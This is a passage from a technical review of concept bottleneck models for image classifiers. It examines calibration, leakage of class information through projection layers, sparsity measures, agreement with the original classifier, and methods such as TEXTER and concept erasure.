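VH-CBM's scores are also much better *calibrated*. When it gives images a 70% chance of having a concept, about 70% of them have it. Its calibration error, where 0 is perfect, was between 0.02 and 0.04, compared with 0.14 to 0.40 for the label-free bottleneck. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the label-free outputs were never meant as probabilities, but users need calibrated scores to know when to distrust them.

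CLIP's errors on the skin lesions come from how it matches image vectors to concept names. The same vectors that gave 0.57 when compared with phrases gave 0.88 with a few hundred labels, so they contain much of the information needed to tell the lesions apart. VH-CBM also worked with DINOv3, which has no built-in connection to text, and reached 0.92 on the lesions and 0.94 on the birds. This suggests that someone who wants to interpret a particular backbone could fit labelled concepts to its own features without CLIP, though they would have to label every new concept.

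Labels can't help if the backbone lacks the concept. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that concepts chosen in advance may not be learnable from the available data. Their method first uses sparse autoencoders to extract concepts that a trained model already has, then uses a language model that accepts images to name them and label a subset of the images. They report more accurate concept predictions than earlier bottlenecks, but the labels again come from a model, which can make mistakes.

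Another option is to replace CLIP with a version trained on images and text from the relevant field, such as skin photographs with clinical descriptions. Only the score matrix P would change, and the map would be trained as before. Such a model could better match image vectors to medical terms, which the general CLIP failed to do for the lesions. It might still give "green object" a high score for a green wall, because that error occurs even with everyday words. Neither study by Debole and colleagues included a specialised CLIP. Checking its scores would require expert labels for a few hundred images, about as many as VH-CBM needed for training.

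## Class information that passes through the projection

In tests by Debole and colleagues, the label-free bottleneck's concept scores seemed no better than guesses, but it identified bird species almost as well as a model trained on human concept labels. This is possible because the final layer can use any outputs that carry information about the class, whether or not they match the concepts they are named after.

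### Undoing a projection

Suppose a backbone has two features, f₁ and f₂, and its own classification layer computes the score for "woodpecker" as 3f₁ + f₂. A projection layer turns the features into two named outputs:

"a red head" = f₁ + f₂

"stripes" = f₁ − f₂

A final layer can give the first output a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1:

2(f₁ + f₂) + 1(f₁ − f₂) = 3f₁ + f₂

This is exactly the backbone's score. An explanation of the decision would list a red head as the main reason and stripes as a smaller one, but the two outputs would give the same score if they were named "wheels" and "loud music".

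The same thing happens with any number of features d, as long as the projection has at least d independent outputs, meaning d outputs of which none is a weighted sum of the others. The weight matrix W_c then has a left inverse W_c⁺, for which W_c⁺W_c is the identity matrix. If W holds the weights of any linear classifier on the features, a final layer with the weights WW_c⁺ gives

WW_c⁺W_c f(x) = W f(x)

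Standardising the outputs first makes no difference, because the final layer can compensate for the rescaling and shift with its weights and biases.

### With fewer outputs than features

If the projection has too few outputs, the final layer can only approximate the original score. Suppose the two features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, so the woodpecker score has a variance of 10. With "a red head" alone, the best approximation is 2(f₁ + f₂), and the error, f₁ − f₂, has a variance of 2. With "stripes" alone, the best approximation is f₁ − f₂, and the error has a variance of 8. Averaged over these two cases, using a single output loses half the variance.

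Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version of this for a projection layer that nobody has trained, whose weights are random draws from a normal distribution. For any linear score w · f(x) + b,

E(k) ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d

E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d

- **E(k)** is the mean squared error of the best final layer, averaged over random projections.
- **k** is the number of outputs and **d** is the number of features.
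- **‖w‖²** is the sum of the squared weights in the original score, which is 3² + 1² = 10 in the example.
- **λ_max** is the variance of the features along the direction in which they vary most, which is 1 in the example.

With one output and two features, the bound is 1 × (1 − 1/2) × 10 = 5, the same as the average of the two errors above. On average, k random directions capture a share k/d of the squared length of w. The final layer can't reproduce the rest, which gives the factor 1 − k/d. The bound multiplies this by λ_max, as if the rest lay entirely along the most variable direction, so the real error is usually smaller.

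Schmalwasser and colleagues show that exact recovery can require far fewer than d outputs. If the features always lie in an m-dimensional flat subspace, m random outputs are enough.

The label-free bottleneck for ImageNet has 4,505 outputs for 2,048 features, so a random layer of the same size would lose nothing. But in the trained layer, many outputs are similar because their concepts are similar. The layer may still have 2,048 independent outputs, but distinguishing near-duplicates takes large weights of opposite sign in the final layer, which the penalty on those weights discourages. The bird bottleneck has 211 outputs for 512 features, so the factor in the bound is 0.59. The bound therefore allows a large error in the class scores, but classification only requires the right class to have the highest score.

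### Random phrases and shuffled scores

A concept bottleneck can be accurate even when its concept names are unrelated to the task. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) built bottlenecks directly on CLIP's 512-number image vectors, using phrases drawn at random from a dictionary as concepts. With 64 of these phrases, accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 90%, compared with 94.6% for a linear classifier on the full vectors. The choice of concepts mattered more on CUB, a dataset of bird images, where 400 random phrases reached 52.2% and 400 concepts chosen for the task reached 65.1%.

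*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* includes a harsher test, which shuffles CLIP's scores among the training images so that no image keeps its own. A label-free bottleneck trained on these scores, with a CLIP encoder as its backbone, classified 65.3% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 64.8% when trained on the right scores. The projection layer can learn nothing from the shuffled scores, so its weights probably stay close to their random starting values, and the final layer learns to classify images from a nearly random projection of the backbone features. The test required switching off the filter for poor matches, which would have removed every concept. The filter would therefore have caught this failure, which class accuracy did not reveal.

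Replacing the trained final layer with the correct rule for mapping concepts to classes also exposes the problem. Schmalwasser and colleagues could do this with their computer-generated shapes because each object's shape, colour and texture determine its class. The table gives class accuracy in per cent, and guessing would get about 3%.

| Source of concept labels or scores | Trained final layer | Correct rule |
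|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random noise | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 100 | 4 |

All four models look nearly perfect with a trained final layer, but with the correct rule instead, only the model trained on noisy true labels stays accurate. VLG-CBM does worst even though its outputs were right about 85% of the concepts. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most concepts are absent from any one picture and Grounding DINO struggled to detect those that were present. The trained final layer could still use whatever differences remained in the outputs to tell the classes apart.

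### Five concepts per class

Undoing a projection usually means combining many outputs, so one remedy is to limit how many the final layer can use. Srivastava and colleagues measure this with the *number of effective concepts* (NEC), which is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = (1/C) Σ 1[wᵢⱼ ≠ 0], summed over all classes i and concepts j

Here C is the number of classes, wᵢⱼ is the final layer's weight from concept j to class i, and the bracket equals 1 for each nonzero weight. A layer with three classes that use 4, 5 and 6 concepts has an NEC of 5. To reach a chosen NEC, Srivastava and colleagues trained the final layer with penalties of different strengths, took the version closest to the target and removed the smallest weights until the NEC matched the target exactly.

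They suggest comparing models at an NEC of 5, since a person can easily check five concepts. The original label-free bottlenecks used 25 to 35 concepts per class. The table shows class accuracy in per cent at an NEC of 5. VLG-CBM learns from the object detector's yes-or-no labels, and the random layers are untrained.

| Backbone | Task | Random | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained on CUB | CUB | 68.91 | 53.51 | 75.79 |
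| CLIP's ResNet-50 | CUB | 25.37 | 31.35 | 60.38 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | ImageNet | 41.49 | 60.30 | 73.15 |
| CLIP's ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18.04 | 52.88 | 59.74 |

### Why random outputs beat CLIP's on birds

In the first row, a random projection is 15 points more accurate than one fitted to CLIP's scores. Most of the random projection's accuracy comes from the backbone. This ResNet-18 was trained on CUB, so it produces similar features for photographs of the same species, and almost any weighted sum of those features separates some species from others. With 512 random sums available, the final layer can use five that work well for each species.

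The second row supports this explanation. The task and the number of random outputs are the same, but the backbone is a CLIP encoder that was never trained on the species labels, and the random layer's accuracy falls from 69% to 25%. Part of the drop may instead occur because 512 random outputs can't preserve all 1,024 of this encoder's features.

It is tempting to conclude that CLIP knows little about the parts of birds. The result fits that view, as does the ROC AUC of only 0.66 for CLIP's raw scores on CUB's attributes. A projection layer that learns from unreliable scores may respond to whatever CLIP does notice, such as the background, and lose features that distinguish species. But there are two other reasons why the label-free model might do badly here:

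- **It has fewer outputs to choose from.** It has about 210, less than half as many as the random layer, and some of them overlap.
- **Real concepts apply to many species.** An accurate output for "a red head" separates red-headed birds from the rest but can't tell one red-headed species from another. A random output has no such restriction, so it can carry more information about the species precisely because it has no meaning.

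A comparison by De Santis and colleagues suggests that neither reason accounts for the whole gap. They also used a ResNet-18 trained on CUB and limited explanations to about five concepts. The label-free bottleneck reached 58.1% accuracy, while their own model, which uses concepts extracted from the backbone, reached 73.7% with only 278 outputs. Named concepts can therefore support much higher accuracy at this sparsity. But the comparison doesn't isolate CLIP's errors, because the two models also use different concepts. Testing a random layer with 210 outputs and a layer trained on the human attribute labels would better separate the possible causes of the gap.

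On ImageNet, fitting the projection layer to CLIP's scores raises accuracy by 19 points over a random layer of similar size, so the scores evidently help put the backbone's features in a form that a sparse final layer can use. Oikarinen and colleagues found similar evidence on Places365, using a backbone trained to recognise objects rather than scenes. With 25 to 35 weights per class, a final layer reached 38.5% accuracy when placed directly on the backbone's features and 43.7% when placed on the label-free concept outputs.

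However, an output can also help a sparse layer because it is just another name for a class. De Santis and colleagues show a label-free explanation for a photograph in ImageNet's "bridegroom" class. It uses three concepts, "a wedding", "waiting at the altar" and "groom", and the other 4,520 contribute nothing. The outputs may well be right about this picture, but "groom" explains very little about how the model recognised a bridegroom. Higher accuracy at an NEC of 5 shows that the outputs line up well with the classes, but not that they match the concepts they are named after.

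### What the five largest weights leave out

One could keep a larger final layer and show users only the most important concepts, instead of retraining the layer with fewer weights. Srivastava and colleagues tested whether this explains the model's decisions accurately. For each bird species, they kept the five concepts with the largest weights, set the other weights to zero and ran the model again. The label-free bottleneck's prediction changed for 49.21% of the images.

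Two other bottlenecks built on CLIP did even worse, at 81% and 98%. Only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed, but it already had an NEC of 5, so there was little to remove.

The concepts the test removes aren't quite the ones that a list of top reasons for one image would omit. Such a list ranks concepts by weight times value, so a concept with a modest weight can rank high when its value is extreme. A changed prediction also isn't necessarily wrong. But the contributions do show how much a short list can omit. In one label-free explanation, the largest contribution was 1.96, for "a yellow head", and the concepts outside the top five contributed another 5.53 in total.

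This weakens the study in which people preferred the label-free bottleneck's explanations, because the five concepts they saw may not have been enough to produce the prediction.

Retraining with an NEC of 5 solves the problem of hidden contributions, but the visible ones can still be wrong. Srivastava and colleagues still found wrong and unhelpful explanations when they applied this limit to the older models. One model gave 'series of high, thin "peeps"' as a reason for identifying a bird in a photograph.

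### Whether sparsity cures leakage

Limiting the number of concepts makes it harder to recover the class by combining many outputs, but it doesn't stop a single output from revealing the class. Even with five outputs per class, a lot of class information can still pass through. The random layer reached 69% accuracy on CUB with that limit, while guessing among the 200 species would be right 0.5% of the time.

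VLG-CBM's high accuracy has a similar weakness. De Santis and colleagues replaced its bird concepts with random words, such as "bird pizza", and kept everything else the same, including which concepts belonged to which species. The model nearly matched the original classifier's accuracy with only one or two concepts per prediction. Because the detector's labels depend on the image's class, learning to predict "bird pizza" is almost the same as learning to recognise the species it was assigned to.

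For this experiment, De Santis and colleagues counted concepts using their *number of contributing concepts* (NCC), the average number needed to account for 95% of the total absolute contribution to a class score. If five concepts contribute 4, 3, 2, 0.6 and 0.4, the first four are enough, because they add up to 9.6 out of 10. Unlike NEC, NCC allows a class to draw on different concepts for different images.

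When they had the detector look for every concept in every image, accuracy with random words fell substantially, and real concepts then did slightly better at low NCC. In their own model, real concepts had a clear advantage at an NCC of 3 to 5, but it had mostly disappeared by 10. They conclude that controlling sparsity isn't enough to eliminate leakage.

Wang and Paschke similarly conclude that penalizing the final layer's weights reduces the accuracy of random concepts but can't stop a class from using concepts that belong to another. In one example, an ordinary bottleneck identified a cat partly by "vehicle body paint" and "side doors". They replace the final layer with a decision tree that might first separate animals from vehicles and then domesticated animals from wild ones. Each branching point has its own concepts, so a cat's score depends mainly on those along its path. On CIFAR-10,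 the tree reached 91.6% accuracy with real concepts and 76.5% with random ones, whereas an ordinary bottleneck lost less than two points with random concepts. The tree's accuracy therefore depends much more on what the concepts mean, but 76.5% is still far above the 10% expected from guessing.

A smaller concept list can leak more class information than a larger one. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that leaving out relevant concepts can greatly increase leakage. In synthetic data, *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) generally found higher leakage estimates with 50 concepts than with 200, although leakage was also harder to estimate with so few. When a model learns its concepts and classes together, the remaining outputs can encode information that the missing concepts would have carried. This risk is lower for a label-free projection layer, whose outputs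 don't affect one another in training.

Another approach is to pass only a yes or no for each concept to the final layer. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, the accuracy of such a bottleneck on CIFAR-100 fell to 1%, the same as guessing, when its concept labels were shuffled. With the right labels it reached 62.0%, about three points below the label-free bottleneck. Removing the finer differences between scores therefore blocks much of the leakage and lowers accuracy only modestly. But a yes or no can still reveal the class, as VLG-CBM's outputs do, so the training labels also need to come from images of every class.

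De Santis and colleagues estimate that running the object detector Grounding DINO on all of ImageNet for every concept would take about 300 days on one graphics card. They instead had GPT-4.1 label about 1,000 images per concept, drawn from across the classes, for $0.14 per concept.

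## Whose decision the concept scores explain

A final layer trained on concept outputs makes its own decisions, and its explanations apply to those decisions. Some people want a new classifier they can interpret, while others want to understand the decisions of a classifier they already have. A hospital that switches to a concept bottleneck can use the concept contributions to explain the decisions it now relies on, but a hospital that keeps its old classifier can't do this unless the two classifiers make similar decisions.

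The label-free bottleneck of Oikarinen and colleagues is a new classifier. It keeps the original backbone but replaces the classification layer with one trained on the concept outputs. On ImageNet, accuracy falls from 76.13% to 71.95%, so the two classifiers must give different answers for at least 4.18% of images, or about 2,090 of the 50,000 in the validation set. For each of those images, the bottleneck explains a decision that the original classifier didn't make.

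### Agreement with the original classifier

The quantity to measure is *agreement*, the share of test images that both classifiers assign to the same class:

agreement = (number of images with the same predicted class) / (number of images)

The true labels play no part in this. If both classifiers mistake a strainer for a poke bonnet, they agree on that image.

Accuracy sets only loose limits on agreement. With accuracies of 76.13% and 71.95%, the two classifiers could agree on as many as 95.82% of images or, if they were never wrong about the same image, as few as 48.08%. The real figure is probably near the top of that range, since both classifiers use the same features. But research on bottlenecks usually compares accuracies. *AnyBottle*, for example, reports bottlenecks that match or exceed the original model's accuracy on six datasets. A bottleneck that is more accurate than the original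 must disagree with it on some images.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) shows that similar accuracies can be misleading. It compares a bottleneck's predictions with a simple rule that picks the bird species whose list of concepts is closest to the concepts the model detected. In one configuration, the rule was right for 45.05% of images and a classifier trained on the concept outputs was right for 44.99%. The paper cites this as evidence that the rule approximates the model's decisions well, but the rule agreed with the model's predictions on only 0.03% of images. Random guessing among 200 species would agree on about 0.5%, so the figure may reflect an error such as mismatched class numbers. Comparing accuracies alone would not have revealed the low agreement. In another configuration, agreement was 79.50%.

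Even if a classifier built on the concept scores always agreed with the original, its explanations could be wrong, because a final layer can reproduce the original class scores regardless of how the concept outputs are named. Explaining the original classifier therefore requires both high agreement and evidence that the named concepts drive its decisions.

### Training on the classifier's own predictions

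In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) try to preserve the classifier's original decisions without using CLIP. In the version published in 2026, Sammani and colleagues argue that interpreting a classifier in CLIP's space amounts to interpreting CLIP. This claim is too strong, because the backbones that Moayeri and colleagues aligned to CLIP differed from it on digits and colours. But text-to-concept does ignore the classifier's own predictions.

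The new method uses MiniLM, a text encoder trained on more than a billion pairs of texts and no images. MiniLM turns each class name, in the sentence "an image of a {class}", into a vector uₖ of 384 numbers. A trainable network maps the backbone's features to a vector h(x) of the same length. From this vector, the method computes a probability for each class k:

pₖ = exp(cos(h(x), uₖ)) / Σ exp(cos(h(x), uⱼ)), summed over all classes j

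The loss compares these probabilities with the original classifier's probabilities oₖ:

L = −Σ oₖ log pₖ, summed over all classes k

Training changes only the mapping network. The targets are the classifier's own probabilities, so training needs no class labels, and the network learns to reproduce the classifier's mistakes as well as its correct answers. If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.7 for "zebra" and 0.3 for "horse", training pulls the mapped vector towards both names, but more strongly towards "zebra".

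The loss as printed can't make the two sets of probabilities match. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so with 1,000 classes no pₖ can exceed 0.73%, and classifiers often give their top class far more than that. The method can therefore preserve which class comes first but not the classifier's confidence, unless the code multiplies the cosines by a large constant, as CLIP's training does.

It seems to preserve the top class in most cases. Accuracy fell by an average of about 0.2 points over 40 classifiers, and ResNet-50's fell from 76.13% to 75.80%. These figures don't measure how often the top class stayed the same, but that rate is probably high because training optimizes for it directly.

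For ResNet-50, the mapping network has about 27 million weights, more than ResNet-50 itself and roughly 25 times as many as the linear aligner. With one hidden layer instead of two, accuracy was at best 74.01%. Because the mapping network is so large, its outputs are weaker evidence of what the features contain, as with other large networks that connect models.

### A bottleneck built from text similarities

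To build a bottleneck, Sammani and colleagues encode 20,000 common English words with MiniLM, which gives a vector tⱼ for each word. They exclude class names, their synonyms and broader categories, such as "fish" for a tiger shark. A word's concept score is cos(h(x), tⱼ). Its weight for class k is cos(tⱼ, uₖ), the similarity between the word and the class name. The class score is then

Σ cos(h(x), tⱼ) cos(tⱼ, uₖ), summed over all words j

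The final layer therefore needs no training. The ResNet-50 bottleneck reached 73.9% on ImageNet, so at least 2.2% of its decisions differ from the original classifier's. The most accurate bottleneck reached 86.4%, compared with 87.5% for the original ConvNeXtV2 classifier.

This removes CLIP's errors but makes the explanation depend heavily on the text encoder. The weight from "stripes" to "zebra" is the same for every classifier, because it depends only on the two phrases. The concept scores can have the same weakness, since the mapping network learns only from class probabilities.

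The earlier backbone distinguishes zebras from horses only by their manes. Suppose training maps its features for every zebra image to the vector for "an image of a zebra". Each concept score then equals the word's similarity to the class name, and the word's contribution to the zebra score is the square of that similarity. If the similarity is 0.5 for "stripes" and 0.2 for "mane", they contribute 0.25 and 0.04. The explanation would give stripes as a much stronger reason than the mane, although the backbone detects only the mane.

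Some published errors come from text associations. For the duck called a drake, the top concepts included "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the text encoder associates the word more strongly with the musician Drake. For the African grey, a parrot, they included "tanzania" and "purple". Sammani and colleagues say that such associations make up only about 0.01% of the class score. But the sum includes nearly 20,000 words, so the average word contributes about 0.005%, and a short list of top words may leave out most of the score.

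Other explanations are ambiguous. For a picture of a dumbbell, the top concept was "lift arm on the side". Sammani and colleagues see this as a bias that the classifier learned from training photographs, most of which show an arm lifting the dumbbell. They may be right, but a text encoder would associate dumbbells with arms whatever the photographs showed.

A captioning experiment is better evidence that the classifier matters. Sammani and colleagues had a language model write captions that matched the mapped vector h(x). For a picture of a dog with broccoli, one classifier's caption mentioned only vegetables, another's only a dog, and a third's both. The text encoder was the same each time, so the differences must come largely from the classifiers and their mapping networks. The captions show which objects each classifier responded to, but not which properties of those objects it used.

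Sammani and colleagues also set the scores of five relevant concepts to zero for each of ten ImageNet classes. The ResNet-50 bottleneck's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 76.0%. This confirms that the bottleneck uses those concepts, but it doesn't test the original classifier.

### Starting from the neurons behind a decision

Yamauchi and colleagues' explanation tool, TEXTER, leaves the classifier unchanged, so no second classifier can disagree with it. TEXTER addresses a different weakness of text-to-concept, which describes the whole image even if only part of it mattered to the decision. For one photograph in which the classifier detected a person, text-to-concept gave "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel", while TEXTER gave "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression".

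TEXTER works in three steps:

1. Measure how much each neuron contributes to the predicted class. The measure, called integrated gradients, moves the features gradually from zero to their actual values and adds up each one's effect on the class score. If the next layer is a linear classification layer, the result is simply the feature's value times its weight.
2. Take the six neurons that contribute most and generate an image that activates them as strongly as possible. Yamauchi and colleagues call this the concept image.
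3. Run the concept image through the backbone, map its features to CLIP's space with a linear aligner, and choose the three phrases that match best.

The concept image is useful only if it preserves what led to the decision. To check this, Yamauchi and colleagues tested whether the classifier assigns the concept image the same class as the original photograph. ResNet-50 did so for 92% of 1,000 ImageNet images, but a vision transformer did so for 11%. They attribute the difference to the transformer's more entangled features. After they separated those features with a sparse autoencoder, the transformer's figure rose to 99%.

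These results are less impressive than they look because neurons that contribute a lot to "zebra" usually have large weights for that class, so an image that activates them strongly will often be classified as a zebra. Because the photograph affects the concept image only through the choice of six neurons, the concept image may show the features the classifier uses to recognize zebras in general rather than those it used for this photograph.

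Text models can introduce errors at several points. The aligner learned from photographs, so it may handle artificial images badly, and CLIP may match the aligned vector to the wrong phrase. GPT-3.5 writes 100 of the candidate phrases from the class name alone, and Qwen2.5-VL writes 30 from the photograph and the class name. Every candidate therefore suits the predicted class, so even a random choice would sound reasonable.

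Yamauchi and colleagues included randomly chosen phrases in their tests. In one test, they used CLIPSeg, a CLIP-based model, to find the parts of 100 photographs that matched the chosen phrases. They then gradually revealed those parts on a blank image and measured the score for the predicted class. For ResNet-50, the average score was 0.490 with TEXTER's phrases, 0.482 with random phrases and 0.481 with text-to-concept's. TEXTER's largest advantage over random phrases was 0.549 to 0.508, with a ResNet-50 trained without labels.

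The advantage is consistent across the five classifiers but small. TEXTER's phrases also matched the concept images best, but TEXTER had generated those images. Text-to-concept's phrases matched the original photographs better than TEXTER's did. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that a plausible description may not reflect the evidence the classifier used.

### Erasing sets of concepts

A more direct approach is to test how concepts affect the classifier's output. Canizales and colleagues do this by erasing concepts in CLIP's space, and they look for two kinds of explanation. An **abductive explanation** is a set of concepts that is enough by itself to preserve the prediction, and a **contrastive explanation** is a set whose erasure changes it. Both must be minimal, meaning that no smaller subset has the same effect.

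Testing sets of concepts can reveal concepts that testing each one alone would miss. Suppose a classifier predicts "zebra" as long as either "stripes" or "mane" remains. Erasing only one of them doesn't change the prediction, so neither would seem to matter. The method would find two abductive explanations, {stripes} and {mane}, and one contrastive explanation, {stripes, mane}.

Erasing a concept is complicated because CLIP's vectors for different phrases overlap, so removing one can alter the scores for others. Canizales and colleagues propose an erasure method that makes the smallest possible change to the mapped vector z while setting the erased concepts' scores to zero and leaving the other scores alone:

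r = z − C G⁺ (Cᵀz − s)

Here r is the new vector, C has one column for each concept vector, and s lists the desired scores. G = CᵀC contains the dot products of the concept vectors, and G⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which takes the place of the inverse when some concept vectors are weighted sums of others. With a single concept vector c of length 1, the formula becomes r = z − (c · z)c, which removes the part of z that points along c.

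A list of 300 concepts has 2³⁰⁰ possible subsets, far too many to test. To reduce the work, Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the classifier away from its original prediction. They tested this by adding random concepts to abductive explanations. The prediction stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of checks, depending on the model and the images. An abductive explanation is therefore sufficient in the exact case tested, but it may fail when other erased concepts are restored. Canizales and colleagues prove that contrastive explanations don't depend on the assumption.

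For each of the four groups of images in the main analysis, such as correctly classified cars, at least one erasure method needed no more than five short explanations to cover the whole group. But Canizales and colleagues analysed only images for which erasing the entire concept list changed the prediction, so the results leave out decisions that the list can't account for.

Agreement matters here too, because mapping features into CLIP's space and back can change the prediction by itself. One of the three erasure methods often changed VGG19's prediction even when it erased nothing, so Canizales and colleagues didn't use that method for VGG19. A possible remedy is to map back only the change that the erasure makes and add it to the original features, so that erasing nothing would always leave the prediction unchanged.

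CLIP's text encoder determines which direction each concept name refers to, which can produce strange explanations. The most common explanations for satellite pictures of farmland included "fairy" and "coal", and one for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". The classifier here was also a CLIP model, so the text vectors are a more likely cause than a poor match between its features and CLIP's. Erasing these directions may have affected the prediction, but the names don't describe what the method erased.

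### Finding directions before naming them

Text has less influence if one finds the directions in the backbone first and names them afterwards. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, point out that a concept list written in advance assumes that the backbone encodes those concepts. Their method instead starts with a table A of the backbone's features, with one row per image, and looks for two tables U and C whose product is as close to A as possible:

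minimise ‖A − UCᵀ‖², with no negative entries in U or C

Each column of C is a direction in the feature space, and each row of U gives the amount of each direction in one image. This step uses neither text nor labels. When Schrodi and colleagues removed the blade from a picture of a chainsaw, the similarity between the image's features and one of these directions fell sharply. This result connects the direction to the blade without relying on a name.

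The method then trains a new final layer, so it too produces a new classifier. It sets a direction's score to zero unless the score exceeds a learned threshold. As a result, it uses an average of 21 of the 3,000 directions for each ImageNet image, whereas the label-free bottleneck uses about 4,238 of its 4,521 concepts.

The table compares bottlenecks for a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe. The last column gives the smallest share of ImageNet images on which the two classifiers could disagree, given their accuracies. All figures are percentages.

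| Bottleneck | Original accuracy | Bottleneck accuracy | Minimum disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free | 80.9 | 78.1 | 2.8 |
| Sammani and colleagues | 80.3 | 78.1 | 2.2 |
| Schrodi and colleagues, with thresholds | 80.9 | 79.0 | 1.9 |
| Schrodi and colleagues, without thresholds | 80.9 | 79.6 | 1.3 |

One can avoid training a new classifier by keeping the original classification layer. If f(x) is approximately Σ uⱼcⱼ, where uⱼ is the amount of direction cⱼ in the image, then the original class score is approximately

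w · f(x) ≈ Σ uⱼ(w · cⱼ), summed over all directions j

where w holds the original layer's weights for the class, and any constant is left out. Each term is the contribution of one direction to the original classifier's score, and the only discrepancy comes from the error in reconstructing the features. TEXTER uses the same idea when it runs the original classification layer on a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction.

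The directions still need names, which can come from CLIP-Dissect or from a language model, as in the method of De Santis and colleagues. Either approach could still label the zebra backbone's one direction "stripes".

A wrong name does less damage here than in a label-free bottleneck. It doesn't change the direction or the direction's contribution to the class score, so a person who discovers the mistake can fix it by renaming the direction. In a label-free bottleneck, CLIP's scores for "stripes" also determined the direction, so renaming the output wouldn't correct it. A better direction would require new scores and new training.
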